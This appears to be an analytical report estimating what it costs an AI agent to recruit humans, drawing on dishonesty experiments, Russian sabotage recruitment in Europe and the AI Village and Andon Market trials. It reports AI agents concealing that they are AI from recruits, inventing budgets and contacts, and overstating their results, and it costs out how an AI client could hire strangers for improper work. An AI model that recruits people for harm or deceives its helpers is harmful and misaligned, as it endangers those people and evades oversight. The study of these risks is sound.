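Whether a client needs to pay more depends on who can do the job. If anyone can do it and people decide independently, a compliance rate of 33% means that asking ten strangers gets at least one yes about 98% of the time. But if the client needs four particular people, perhaps because each has seen a different quarter of a document, all four agree only about 1% of the time. Doubling the compliance rate raises that to about 20%.

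People who want to protect sensitive material can use the same arithmetic. Lasecki and colleagues discuss dividing such material among several workers so that nobody sees all of it, but warn that a large enough group working together could still reassemble it.

### Openly dishonest instructions

A worker who copies card details may not think about what the client wants them for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested requests whose purpose was much clearer. In one experiment, 975 Americans on Prolific each reported ten die rolls on behalf of other participants, who earned more for higher numbers. These clients had written the helpers' instructions beforehand. Some asked for an accurate report, while others asked for as much money as possible, and one told the helper to "please cheat for the maximum".

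Helpers followed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In another experiment, 869 people reported a client's earnings in a tax game, and 35% of the earnings they declared went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 26% of helpers did so.

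A client therefore has to ask about 2.4 people to get one full cheat in the die-roll task, and 3.8 in the tax game. For honest instructions, a client has to ask barely more than one person, since the institute puts compliance at over 96%, though the paper's breakdown gives 90% for human helpers in the tax game. Nearly everyone could follow an honest instruction, so carelessness explains few of the refusals.

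Some of those refusals were only partial. In the tax game, 39% of helpers who were told to declare nothing declared part of the income, and 35% declared all of it. A client who would accept any reduction in tax could use 65% of helpers, and would need to ask about 1.5 people on average to find one.

Helpers had a financial reason to obey. In the die-roll task, they worked through four sets of instructions, and the researchers picked one set at random and paid 5 cents for each roll reported as the client wanted. The standard sequence of ten rolls included two sixes, so a helper who reported it honestly to a client who wanted all sixes would earn 10 cents instead of 50 if that set was picked. Since each set had a one-in-four chance of being picked, honesty cost an average of 10 cents per dishonest instruction. More than half of the helpers accepted at least part of that loss. Everyone had the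 same bonus scheme, so the experiment doesn't show how many more would have cheated for $5.

Compliance may have been lower in the tax game because cheating took money from a charity. The games differed in other ways too, including how the bonus worked, so this is only a plausible guess.

A client on a crowdwork site who pays only for results loses time to these refusals but almost no money. Refusals matter more when the client has to pay to reach people. In the political experiments, each conversation through the Meta advert that offered participants no payment cost $3.68. If people recruited this way complied as often as Köbis and colleagues' helpers did, the client would spend $8.76 on conversations for each full cheat in the die-roll task and $14.15 in the tax game, compared with about $3.83 for an honest helper.

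The client could also ask another AI to do work that a computer can do. GPT-4 followed fully dishonest instructions 93% of the time in the die-roll task and 61% in the tax game. Human helpers are worth paying mainly when the job needs a body, a bank account or access that software lacks.

### When the client is an AI

The helpers in the die-roll and tax experiments knew that they were acting for other people. They might have followed an AI more readily because it seemed neutral, or less readily because they doubted that it understood moral questions.

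In 2023 the *Journal of Business Ethics* published a set of experiments on compliance with questionable requests, with 1,701 participants. In the first, 491 Mechanical Turk workers imagined being a personnel officer at a company in financial trouble and recommended a pay cut of up to $5,000 for an employee who was a single parent. After this initial recommendation, their boss told them to cut the salary by $4,151, on the grounds that single parents tend to miss more work. The boss was a senior personnel specialist for some participants and a computer program for others.

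The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards the boss's figure:

adherence = (final cut − initial cut)/(boss's figure − initial cut)

Average adherence was 0.31 with the human boss and 0.24 with the AI. At those averages, someone who had first suggested a cut of $1,000 would have raised it to about $1,977 for the human and $1,756 for the AI. People mostly resisted the instruction itself, and they resisted slightly more when the boss was an AI.

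If knowing that the client is an AI reduces compliance in the same proportion, by about 23%, the compliance rate would fall to about 33% in the die-roll task and 20% in the tax game. To find one person who complies, a client would have to ask 3.1 people instead of 2.4 in the die-roll task, and 5.0 instead of 3.8 in the tax game. These are only rough estimates, because adherence to a suggested pay cut is not the same as agreeing to cheat.

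The difference could well be smaller for a one-off client. It was greatest among people who said they generally obeyed their superiors without question, which suggests that the program lacked some of a human boss's authority. A stranger offering 5 cents has little authority either way. Participants also thought the program was less able to think and feel than the human boss, and this perception was associated with lower adherence. People may see a smaller gap now that AI systems converse fluently. In Chen and colleagues' college-fees experiment, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a teacher.

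The effect depends on the helper knowing that the client is an AI. In February, almost every listing on RentAHuman was labelled "human", whether a person or an AI had posted it, and GPT-4 got a person to solve its puzzle by denying that it was a robot. If a platform reliably identified AI clients, improper help might cost somewhat more, but on this evidence most people who would have complied with a human would still comply with an AI.

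An AI between the client and the helper can also make it easier for the client to pursue something improper without asking for it. In other experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When participants instead set a machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit, they did not have to tell it to lie, and only about 15% chose full accuracy. Similarly, an agent's owner could set it a profit target and never learn what it had asked strangers to do.

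A more direct test would have an agent hire people for mildly improper tasks and tell a random half of them that it is an AI. This would avoid two weaknesses of the pay-cut experiment, in which the employee was imaginary and participants had nothing to gain by obeying.

### Trust, stakes and the freedom to refuse

People who take paid tasks on a well-known platform may assume that someone has checked the tasks for safety. Some of the forum users who vouched for Christin and colleagues' program were reassured that their antivirus software had not flagged it, although such software often misses new threats. Such trust raises compliance, so the results probably overstate how many people would comply with a stranger who contacted them unexpectedly.

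They are less misleading for a client on the same platform, who benefits from the same trust. The researchers deliberately made an offer that a criminal could have copied, including the consent form. Trust is a bigger problem for the die-roll and tax experiments, because those helpers knew they were in a study and some may have treated "cheat for me" as a rule of the game rather than a request to do wrong.

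Strangers do accept improper work outside research, however. In *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied websites where clients paid people for malicious online tasks, and found that the number of users and the revenue were both growing rapidly. People who go to such a site have already decided they don't mind that sort of work, so presumably a far smaller share refuse on principle than on Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

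The small stakes could bias the results either way. People agree more readily to requests that do little harm, but small payments give them little reason to agree. In the card experiments, making the details look real roughly halved compliance, and raising the pay roughly doubled it. Higher pay may not always offset greater harm, though. Someone who would copy a card number for 50 cents might refuse to injure a person at any price, and experiments that are safe enough to run can't show how serious the harm must be before people refuse any payment.

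Participants were also free to refuse and lost little money by doing so. Turning down the unknown program cost them at most $1, and reporting the die rolls honestly cost about 40 cents. People in debt, or with a boss who can fire them, are less free to refuse, so the results probably understate how often they would comply. A stranger who sees a task online can refuse as easily as the participants could, so the results need little adjustment for that case.

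More importantly, agreeing in these experiments was almost as safe as refusing, since nobody risked arrest by misreporting a die roll. If a request could get the helper into real trouble, fewer people would agree, or they would want much more money.

The client also risks being reported. Lasecki and colleagues describe workers who went out of their way to contact them about the suspicious task, but don't say how many did. Suppose 1% of the people asked report the request, and each report costs the client an account worth $10. That adds 10 cents per person asked, or about 30 cents per helper at a compliance rate of 33%, which is six times the 5 cents in pay.

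A more alarming request is likely to increase reports as well as refusals. If it doubles the chance of a report and halves the share of people who agree and deliver, the expected loss per helper, rL/(pq) in the cost formula, quadruples. In this example it rises from 30 cents to $1.20, even if the client's loss from each report stays the same.

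## Sabotage in Europe: strangers recruited over messaging apps

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, hundreds of people across Europe appear to have risked prison by agreeing to commit arson, vandalism and other sabotage, many of them for clients they had never met. Participants in the experiments described above did not face that risk. Western officials attribute the sabotage to Russian intelligence services, while Russia denies any connection.

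The recruiters in these cases were human, but many recruits knew their client only as an anonymous account that sent messages and promised money. An AI client could look the same to them.

### Incidents, recruits and offers

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, keeps a database of incidents with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 people who took part. The Associated Press had counted at least 192 attacks by June 2026, according to Global News' *2 men sentenced to prison for arson*, but that total includes cyberattacks. ACLED, which monitors political violence, maps 190 events, including ones where it only suspects Russian involvement.

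About 95% of the 172 had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to figures from the risk firm Dragonfly reported by Cole (2026) in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*. European countries had expelled about half of the officers working under diplomatic cover, so Russia may have turned to strangers because it had lost officers rather than because strangers were better value.

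Many of the recruits badly needed money. The largest group in ICCT's data consists of people from former Soviet states who had settled elsewhere in Europe and were often unemployed or in debt. Of the 172, 44 had a criminal record and 25 were 21 or younger. Only 26 clearly supported the Kremlin, and most of them were still willing to take payment.

Pay started at a few euros for graffiti, according to the German broadcaster DW. ICCT found that people who travelled to another country for a job mostly got a few hundred euros, while committed supporters often got several thousand for more ambitious attacks. The table also lists offers for particular tasks, taken from ICCT, court records and press reports. The press reports include The Independent's *Criminal proxies jailed for arson attacks targeting Keir Starmer* (2026), the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business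 in London* and a less reliable source, the Serbian tabloid Kurir's *TAJNI RAT RUSIJE U EVROPI*.

| Task | Offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism against mosques in Britain | £100 | ICCT links the channels that made the offer to graffiti at several London sites |
| Arson of a British police vehicle | £2,500 | ICCT mentions no such fire |
| Arson of a car and two homes in London | £3,000 | The recruit set all three fires and got nothing |
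| Arson at an industrial site in Poland | $4,000 | Police arrested the recruit beforehand |
| Arson at a London warehouse | £9,000 to the organiser | The organiser got about €5,000 |
| Arson at a Czech warehouse | 35,000, currency not stated | The organiser was still looking for someone to do it |
| Attacks on two businesses in London | £20,000 to £30,000 | Police arrested the organiser first |

The largest offers are for jobs that, as far as the court record shows, nobody carried out. They are poor evidence of what such work costs, because clients can offer almost any amount when they may never have to pay it.

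### The London warehouse fire

On 20 March 2024, a fire at an East London warehouse that handled goods for Ukraine caused about £1.3 million of damage but injured no one. The judge in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation under state control, had commissioned the fire. Earl organised it from Leicester, and four other men helped arrange it or carry it out.

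ICCT classifies Earl's group as Kremlin supporters, but the judge thought Earl's expressions of support might have been role play and attributed the crime mainly to greed. The other four did not know the purpose of the fire until afterwards.

| Participant | Promised | Received, as far as is known | Custody for the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | £9,000 | €5,000 | 9 years |
| Jake Reeves | £8,000 | Nothing | 9 years |
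| Nii Kojo Mensah | £20,000 | Nothing | 9 years |
| Two others | Not stated | Not stated | 8 and 7 years |

Mensah's £20,000 is more than twice what Earl was due, so either somebody promised money that did not exist or the figures are unreliable. Several of the figures come from what the defendants told probation officers or a psychiatrist. The court had also begun proceedings to confiscate what Earl made from crime, which gave Earl a reason to understate the payment.

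The client apparently withheld part of the fee even though the fire did so much damage. The judge said the client thought the work was clumsy, while the BBC reports that Earl had acted early and without approval.

Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire and had arrested all five men within 19 weeks. Their prison terms for the fire alone total 42 years. The only payment on record works out to about €120 for each of those years. Earl's full sentence, which also covers the planned attacks in London and drug offences, is 17 years in custody and six on licence. A sixth man, who knew about the fire but took no part in it, got seven years for failing to tell the police.

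### Unpaid and unreliable helpers

In a second London case, in May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych set fire to a car and two homes linked to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, for a client known only by an alias. A senior police officer said the plot resembled Russian state-backed sabotage and the client was probably in Russia. According to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), the client was unhappy with the first job and paid nothing for it. Lavrynovych accepted the next two anyway, and the client didn't pay for those either.

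The judge described a man who could not always afford enough food and whose father needed medical treatment. A promise of £3,000 may be enough to persuade someone in that position, even from a client who has already failed to pay, though many other people would presumably refuse the same offer from a client who had always paid.

Two other men were less reliable recruits. One, a middleman who was never promised more than £100, declined to take part in the first fire but found someone else to help. That person agreed without knowing what the job was and ran off after finding out. Lavrynovych got seven years in prison and the middleman got two. The jury acquitted the third man, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026).

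A recruit can also agree, stay in touch and still not do the work. In the Polish case in the table, the man told investigators he had changed his mind and planned to claim the $4,000 with a picture of a different building that had already burned down. He said this after his arrest, so he had a strong motive to lie. If it is true, a client would have to spend more on checking, because a photograph alone would not prove the job was done.

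### From pay to cost per helper

Western officials say the campaign costs Russia "next to nothing", according to the Associated Press' *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign*. They reason in part that even a foiled plot helps Russia by taking up the time of police and intelligence services. But a client that needs a parcel collected or a server rented gets nothing from a failed attempt. Most of the known sabotage also did little damage, so even the completed jobs may have been worth little to such a client.

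The €5,000 that Earl reported works out at €1,000 for each of the five participants. The cost per effective helper also includes the recruiter's time spent finding and managing them. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a dance instructor who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. If such a recruiter cost €30,000 a year, an invented figure, and found twelve people in that time, each recruit would cost €2,500 before any pay.

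Some of those recruits will not deliver. The first edition of the ICCT and GLOBSEC study, which DW summarised, covered 110 plots, of which 89 went ahead and authorities foiled 21. That is a success rate of 81%. If the same share of recruits delivered and the client paid only those who did, each effective helper would cost

€2,500/0.81 + €1,000 ≈ €4,100

If only half of them delivered, the cost would be €6,000. Pay would make up between a sixth and a quarter of the total, and the recruiter's time would make up the rest. An AI could save a client the most on the recruiter's time, because it could handle long exchanges with many people for very little money.

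Arrests add to the cost of recruitment because they stop a client from using the same person again. Police arrested Earl while he was working on a second job, so the client got only one fire for whatever it had spent on finding him. But the judge noted that the warehouse case had exposed no Russian national to discovery or capture, and the client in the Starmer case remains unidentified. The client's loss from a report (L in the cost formula) was therefore small compared with the years that the recruits lost.

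Other organisers have been identified. Ukraine's security service has named a Russian military intelligence officer who it says directed the agent accused of a railway attack in Poland in November 2025. But being named does limited harm to an organiser who stays in Russia. A November 2026 paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, found that arrests can disrupt networks but are unlikely to deter the services that direct them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*. Being identified would do much more harm to an AI agent that its owner, bank or hosting company could shut down.

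In May 2026, Poland's internal security service reported that Russia was moving from one-time recruits found online to organised criminal cells, and that it preferred people with police or military experience (*Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This change suggests that cheap recruits have drawbacks, though Russia may simply want to do more damage than amateurs can.

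The change is also far from complete. In November, the IISS still found that unskilled recruits were by far the largest group, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*. The number of arson attacks in its data rose from seven to 14 in the year to September 2026. People are evidently still willing to do such work despite long prison sentences and stories of unpaid recruits.

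### How many were caught

Poland's security service opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous 33 years, and reported 62 arrests. Some of the cases concerned Belarus or China. The suspects in the Polish railway attack escaped to Belarus, but Italian police caught two men who had set fire to a Ukrainian restaurant in Estonia. One, who had also burned a supermarket, was sentenced to six and a half years in prison, and the other to two and a half, of which he had to serve six months, according to Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus*.

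Arrests are an imperfect count of helpers. In August 2026, a court in Stuttgart sentenced one man to a year and three months for preparing arson attacks and acquitted the two men arrested with him (Simsek, 2026, *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot*).

The larger difficulty is that cases often become known through an arrest, so the known cases can overstate the share of recruits who are caught. If 100 recruits each complete a job and police catch 20 of them, researchers might learn about all 20 from the trials but trace only five of the other 80. Their database would contain 25 recruits, 80% of them caught, when the true figure is 20%.

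ICCT's count may be missing many cases. ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years, but also reports that German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely identified who was responsible. If Russia was behind even a tenth of those, that would be 32 incidents in one year, more than twice ICCT's four-year total for Germany.

ICCT's other figures also suggest that many participants remain unknown. About 90% of the 172 known participants worked with at least one other person. If each of the 172 took part in only one incident, they could account for at most about 95 of the 151 incidents. Some took part in several, so the known participants could account for more than that, but probably not for all 151. The warehouse fire might have passed for ordinary arson if a trainee detective had not noticed that the business was Ukrainian-owned.

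### The people who said no

People who ignored or refused an offer are even harder to count than those who took part and got away. The judge in the warehouse case mentioned at least eight recruitment adverts on a channel with more than 500,000 subscribers. The 172 known participants did not all come from that channel, but even if they had, they would be about one in 2,900 of its subscribers. Many subscribers may never have seen the adverts or may live far from Europe, so this fraction is not a take-up rate. The number of recruits is therefore weak evidence of how readily people agree.

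Researchers could count everyone who refused in the experiments on petty wrongdoing, but the sabotage cases provide no evidence that those compliance rates apply to serious crimes.

Missing cases bias a cost estimate in different directions. Leaving out refusals makes the take-up rate look too high and helpers too cheap. Leaving out foiled plots also makes helpers look too cheap, and the ICCT and GLOBSEC researchers believe there are significantly more of these than the 21 they found, because intelligence services do not always disclose them. Helpers look too expensive if the data omit recruits who got away, which makes arrest look too likely, or successful attacks that nobody has linked to Russia, which makes the completion rate look too low.

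The known fees could be lower or higher than what recruits are usually paid. Careless amateurs may be easier to catch than well-paid professionals, which would bias the known fees downward, but police also investigate a burned warehouse more thoroughly than graffiti, which would bias them upward.

Refusals might not cost much in themselves. If each approach costs €3, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid for a conversation with a chatbot, finding one person who agrees and delivers costs €300 if one in a hundred does, and €3,000 if one in a thousand does. A state can easily afford €3,000, but an AI agent with a $100 spending cap cannot.

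Reports to the police could matter more. If 1% of the people approached made a report, a client that needed a thousand approaches to recruit each helper would face ten reports per helper, compared with one if it needed only a hundred. Incident databases cannot show which number of approaches is closer to the truth, because an approach that someone turned down and reported may never lead to an incident. Police forces could help by publishing how many such reports they receive.

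## AI Village and Andon Market: agents that recruited people themselves

In two public trials, AI agents recruited people themselves. The clients in the sabotage cases, by contrast, were human, and nobody knows how many of the clients on RentAHuman are agents. In AI Village, agents with no money looked for volunteers. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent with $100,000 hired staff. In both trials, the agents often needed help from people standing by.

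### An event with no budget

In May 2025, after the four agents in AI Village had just raised $2,000 for charity, the people running the project let them choose their next goal. The agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and access to a group chat that visitors could join. They had no budget, but OpenAI's model o3 made one up and began using it to search for a venue.

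On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco. The project page, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, puts the number at about 25, and gives the work as "48 agent hours". That figure seems to count the hours when the Village was running, since the project took up 24 weekdays at two hours a day. Four agents working throughout would make 192 hours, or 8.3 for each person who came. (The recap mentions 26 days, which would make it 208 hours and 9.0 per person.)

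Most of that time had little to do with finding people. The agents looked for a venue for over three weeks, and by AI Digest's count they sent only eight emails to venues. One venue's price was $7,500. On 10 June a staff member told them to stop looking, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. Seven working days remained, which is 56 agent-hours, or 2.4 per attendee. Even then the agents lost time looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had invented and the others had saved to their memories as fact. They kept looking after several people told them it did not exist.

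Two days before the event, the agents still thought nobody had signed up. Then Claude Opus 4 opened the form and found eight names. They also needed someone to read the story aloud. Opus emailed two people from the list, and both said yes, but by then another agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had found a volunteer through a Twitter post. All three people were willing to do it unpaid, at a day or two's notice.

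The volunteer was Larissa Schiavo, whose first-hand account, *PRIMARY HOPE*, gives curiosity as the main reason for helping. Schiavo was working with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might be conscious or deserve rights, and expected most other people to ignore the request as spam, or to agree and then not turn up. The audience was also unusual, consisting mostly of people Schiavo knew, including a fiancé and a boss, and others interested in AI safety. One person said they had flown in from Texas. By the end of the season, Sonnet's Twitter account had over 400 followers and the project had its own chat and newsletter, a following that an agent needing a parcel collected in an ordinary town would not have.

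The agents also supported their volunteer poorly. Seventeen minutes after writing to Schiavo, they were discussing an urgent follow-up. But when Schiavo wrote back three times, they didn't answer, because their two hours for the day were over. The step-by-step guide they had promised never arrived. The slides arrived 52 minutes before the event was due to start. By then, Schiavo had decided to go to the park anyway, with a laptop and a satellite internet connection. Partway through the event, the story broke off at a point where the audience had voted on what should happen next. Schiavo alerted the agents in the chat, and they repaired the slides.

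A less determined helper would have had good reasons to stay at home. Schiavo's effort appears in the cost formula as a high completion rate, q, but crediting the agents with it would be a mistake.

Their lack of money did hold the agents back. After the reading, they tried to order Schiavo a pizza from one delivery website after another, but failed because they had no credit card. But when they proposed a second gathering with cake, Schiavo offered to spend up to $100 on supplies and Eleos offered $250. This is about the most harmless form of the gap in a resource cap described at the beginning, since the agents' budget of zero didn't limit what outsiders would spend on their plans.

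### The park clean-up

In February 2026 the Village, by then running newer models, had five working days to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes how the agents chose Devoe Park in the Bronx, an area with 260 litter complaints, and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. They formally requested human helpers at both parks but got no replies. Articles and public posts worked better, and by Friday 13 people had signed up, ten for the Bronx and three for San Francisco. One mentioned an article about why parks stay dirty.

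Nobody reports how many people saw the formal requests or the posts, so there is not enough evidence for the project page's conclusion that people would rather come forward than be asked. If a dozen people saw the requests and several thousand saw the posts, a person who saw a request could have been more likely to help than a person who saw a post, and the requests could still have recruited nobody.

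Once again one enthusiastic volunteer, Alice, did much of the work. She spread the word on Tumblr and organised a group of four for the Bronx. If the ten sign-ups include those four, the group makes up 40% of them. Alice also cleaned a park in Philadelphia alone, without being asked, and sent the agents before-and-after photographs.

That is the only clean-up the page documents. The page covers Monday to Friday, and the Bronx event was on the Saturday, so the 13 are people who agreed to come, and how many did is unknown. The summary, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, still credits the agents with having recruited people to clean a park, though the page warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The same model's summary of the 2025 event gets the turnout about right when compared with Schiavo's account, but it reports that the audience voted for the hero to trust a friend, whereas Schiavo remembers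 the audience choosing the opposite. The model's counts therefore deserve more trust than its descriptions of events, and its claim that the agents recruited people for the clean-up should carry little weight.

The clean-up page lists "20 agent hours". If this again means running time, the agents ran for four hours a day, and since at least five took part, they worked at least 100 hours in total.

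| Project | Agent-hours | People | Agent-hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story event, all the work | 192 | 23 attended | 8.3 |
| Story event, after the venue search | 56 | 23 attended | 2.4 |
| Park clean-up | at least 100 | 13 signed up | at least 7.7 |

If only half of the 13 turned up, the clean-up took over 15 agent-hours per volunteer. An hour of an agent's work can cost anywhere from pennies to many dollars, depending on the model and how much it writes, so the table measures effort rather than money.

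Mistakes could easily have wasted that effort. On the Thursday an agent discovered that the project's documents gave the wrong address for Devoe Park, which would have sent all ten Bronx volunteers to a different park three miles away. The calendar file also had the wrong date, and email filters quarantined many of the confirmations. In San Francisco the parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed that clean-up, leaving its three volunteers with nothing to do.

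### Hiring staff for a shop

Andon Labs is a startup that tests whether AI agents can run businesses. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave the debit card to Luna, an agent then running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. The shop opened on 10 April 2026, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report.

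Luna needed people to open the door, stock the shelves and watch for shoplifters. According to Claw Times, which cites the company's blog, Luna had profiles on three job sites and listings online within five minutes. Over 100 people applied, more than three times as many as for the median listing in RentAHuman's first weeks.

Luna then interviewed about 20 of the applicants in short calls. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that some applicants got an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and Petersson told Good Morning America that some offers came after about three. At 15 minutes each, 20 interviews take five hours, which an agent can fit into a day at almost no expense. Luna turned down applicants from computer science for having no retail experience. The founders say they watched the hiring and did not intervene.

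Reports differ on how many people it hired. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and Moneywise both say two, and Luna's blog post for Andon Market, *On Running a Real Business*, names two. But The Star gives wages for three people, and an employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that there had been three. It probably hired three, with the third joining after the others.

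Of the three, the man earned $24 an hour and the two women earned $22, without health benefits. Luna attributed the difference to the man's greater retail experience. San Francisco's minimum wage rose to $19.61 in July, according to the city's Office of Labor Standards Enforcement, so Luna's wages were 12% to 22% above the legal minimum. They were lower than what most people on RentAHuman were asking. A full-time worker on $22 an hour costs $880 a week before taxes. The $100,000 would have paid one such worker for a little over two years if Luna had spent it on nothing else.

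### What the applicants did not know

Luna did not mention in the listings that it was an AI, telling its makers that doing so would "likely deter good applicants", The Next Web reports. It kept its camera off during interviews but said it was an AI if asked. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes an applicant who politely pointed out that the camera was off, to which Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Felix Johnson, who got the $24 job, had been wary because of AI scams, according to Moneywise.

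Luna may have been right that the truth would put people off, but no applicant saw an honest listing, so this can't be checked. Honesty would probably have done little harm to its recruiting. Luna had 100 applicants for 20 interviews, so it could have filled every interview even if 80 of them had dropped out. The experiment with an imaginary pay cut, described earlier, also found only a modest difference in how far people followed a human boss and an AI one.

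People who took the job also took less risk than someone who runs an errand for an anonymous client. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Andon Labs legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". According to bzh.life, people at the company sort out the pay if Luna cancels a shift, and Moneywise reports that they still approve significant purchases. Luna could also upload the company's articles of incorporation when it posted its listings.

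An agent without a company behind it could offer none of this. A well-written advertisement might still draw 100 applications, but the agent would lose some of those people when they asked who would be paying them. The speed of Luna's hiring is good evidence about the cost of finding candidates, but weaker evidence about what an agent acting alone would spend to get them to agree.

### Seventeen late arrivals

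Luna had trouble managing employees as soon as it had them. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking for somebody to come in, The Next Web reports. Later that month it scheduled staff so badly that the shop stayed closed for three days. Rent for those days was about $750. Luna estimated that the shop had to take in around $500 a day to break even, so the closure also put it about $1,500 behind.

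Then one employee began arriving late almost every day. Under Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal, but the handbook had dropped out of the agent's working memory. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes logs in which the employee announced a 10:45 arrival and Luna answered that this was no problem because the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. One Sunday, the same employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

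The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded six of these, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising The Decoder. At that rate, the third late arrival would have come at about the fourth shift, so the handbook would have allowed a warning about 19 shifts earlier.

The Next Web says that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months. This appears inconsistent with the logs. After a staff member at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the handbook, Luna wrote that there was no earlier formal step on file and proposed a verbal warning. The staff member then told it that several conversations about lateness had already happened offline, and asked whether this person was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this, and a person at the company delivered the news. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee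 in US for being* (2026), summarising a report in Time, adds that Petersson conceded the question about fit was a leading one.

People at Andon Labs noticed the problem, found the rule, supplied the missing history and hinted at the answer, so the company was generous in calling this the first time an AI fired someone. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

The other people in the shop noticed the lack of supervision too. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job they had ever had, under a boss who was "a damn near non-entity". The employee who kept arriving late once asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway, according to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. When the same employee left the shop empty in the middle of a shift, Luna saw this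 on a security camera and immediately messaged them to stop and turn round. It had more trouble dealing with lateness that built up over weeks than with an emergency it could see.

### Supervision in the cost formula

The cost formula was written for a single task. A job lasts longer, and an employee gets paid for a bad shift as well as a good one. If H is everything spent on hiring someone, n is the number of good shifts that person works, w is the pay for a shift, v is the cost of supervising it and q is the share of shifts that go well, the cost of one good shift is

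C = H/n + (v + w)/q

Luna made H very small. Suppose a shift is eight hours at $22 an hour, so w is $176, and there is no supervision to pay for. With six punctual shifts out of 23, q is 0.26 and each punctual shift costs about $675. If $5 of supervision per shift had raised q to 0.9, each punctual shift would have cost about $201.

Counting every late shift as worthless overstates the loss to a shop that missed a quiet hour in the morning, but it is about right for a client who needs somebody at a particular door at a particular time. Either way, better supervision would have saved far more than Luna could still have saved on recruitment.

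Supervising people also means giving them what they need to act. Two doctors from a Boston hospital visited in June and tried to buy mugs, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The Next Web reports that the purchase took two weeks of emails and the mugs arrived broken. Schiavo had faced a similar silence a year earlier and carried on without instructions. A volunteer who cares about the outcome will often fill such gaps for free, while someone paid by the hour has less reason to and may not be allowed to.

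### Trials with later models

By the time of the dismissal, Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one that had opened the shop, but it still needed prompting. Andon Labs thought most models would have done the same. Barmann reports that Luna was hasty again in choosing a replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and might have been under-qualified. About five months after the launch, the $100,000 had fallen to $61,186. In September a reporter from SFGate found no customers in the shop, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

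In Stockholm, Andon Labs opened a café run by an agent called Mona. Lichtenberg describes the same easy start, in which Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers. The café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. But Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also mentions 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

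In Stockholm, the helpers were checking the agent that hired them. This is useful to an agent as long as its staff wish it well and understand what it is trying to do. An agent that hides its purpose loses this protection, because its helpers can't correct a plan they don't know about.

Some of these failures look easy to fix. Ordinary payroll software can count late arrivals and send an alert after the third. Luna's judgement was adequate once somebody had given it the facts, and its first response on rereading its handbook, a verbal warning, was sensible. A reminder system might therefore improve an agent's management more than a cleverer model would, though Mona's eggs suggest that reminders would not catch everything. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.8, and a fair test would put one of them in charge of the same shop without hints from anyone at the company.

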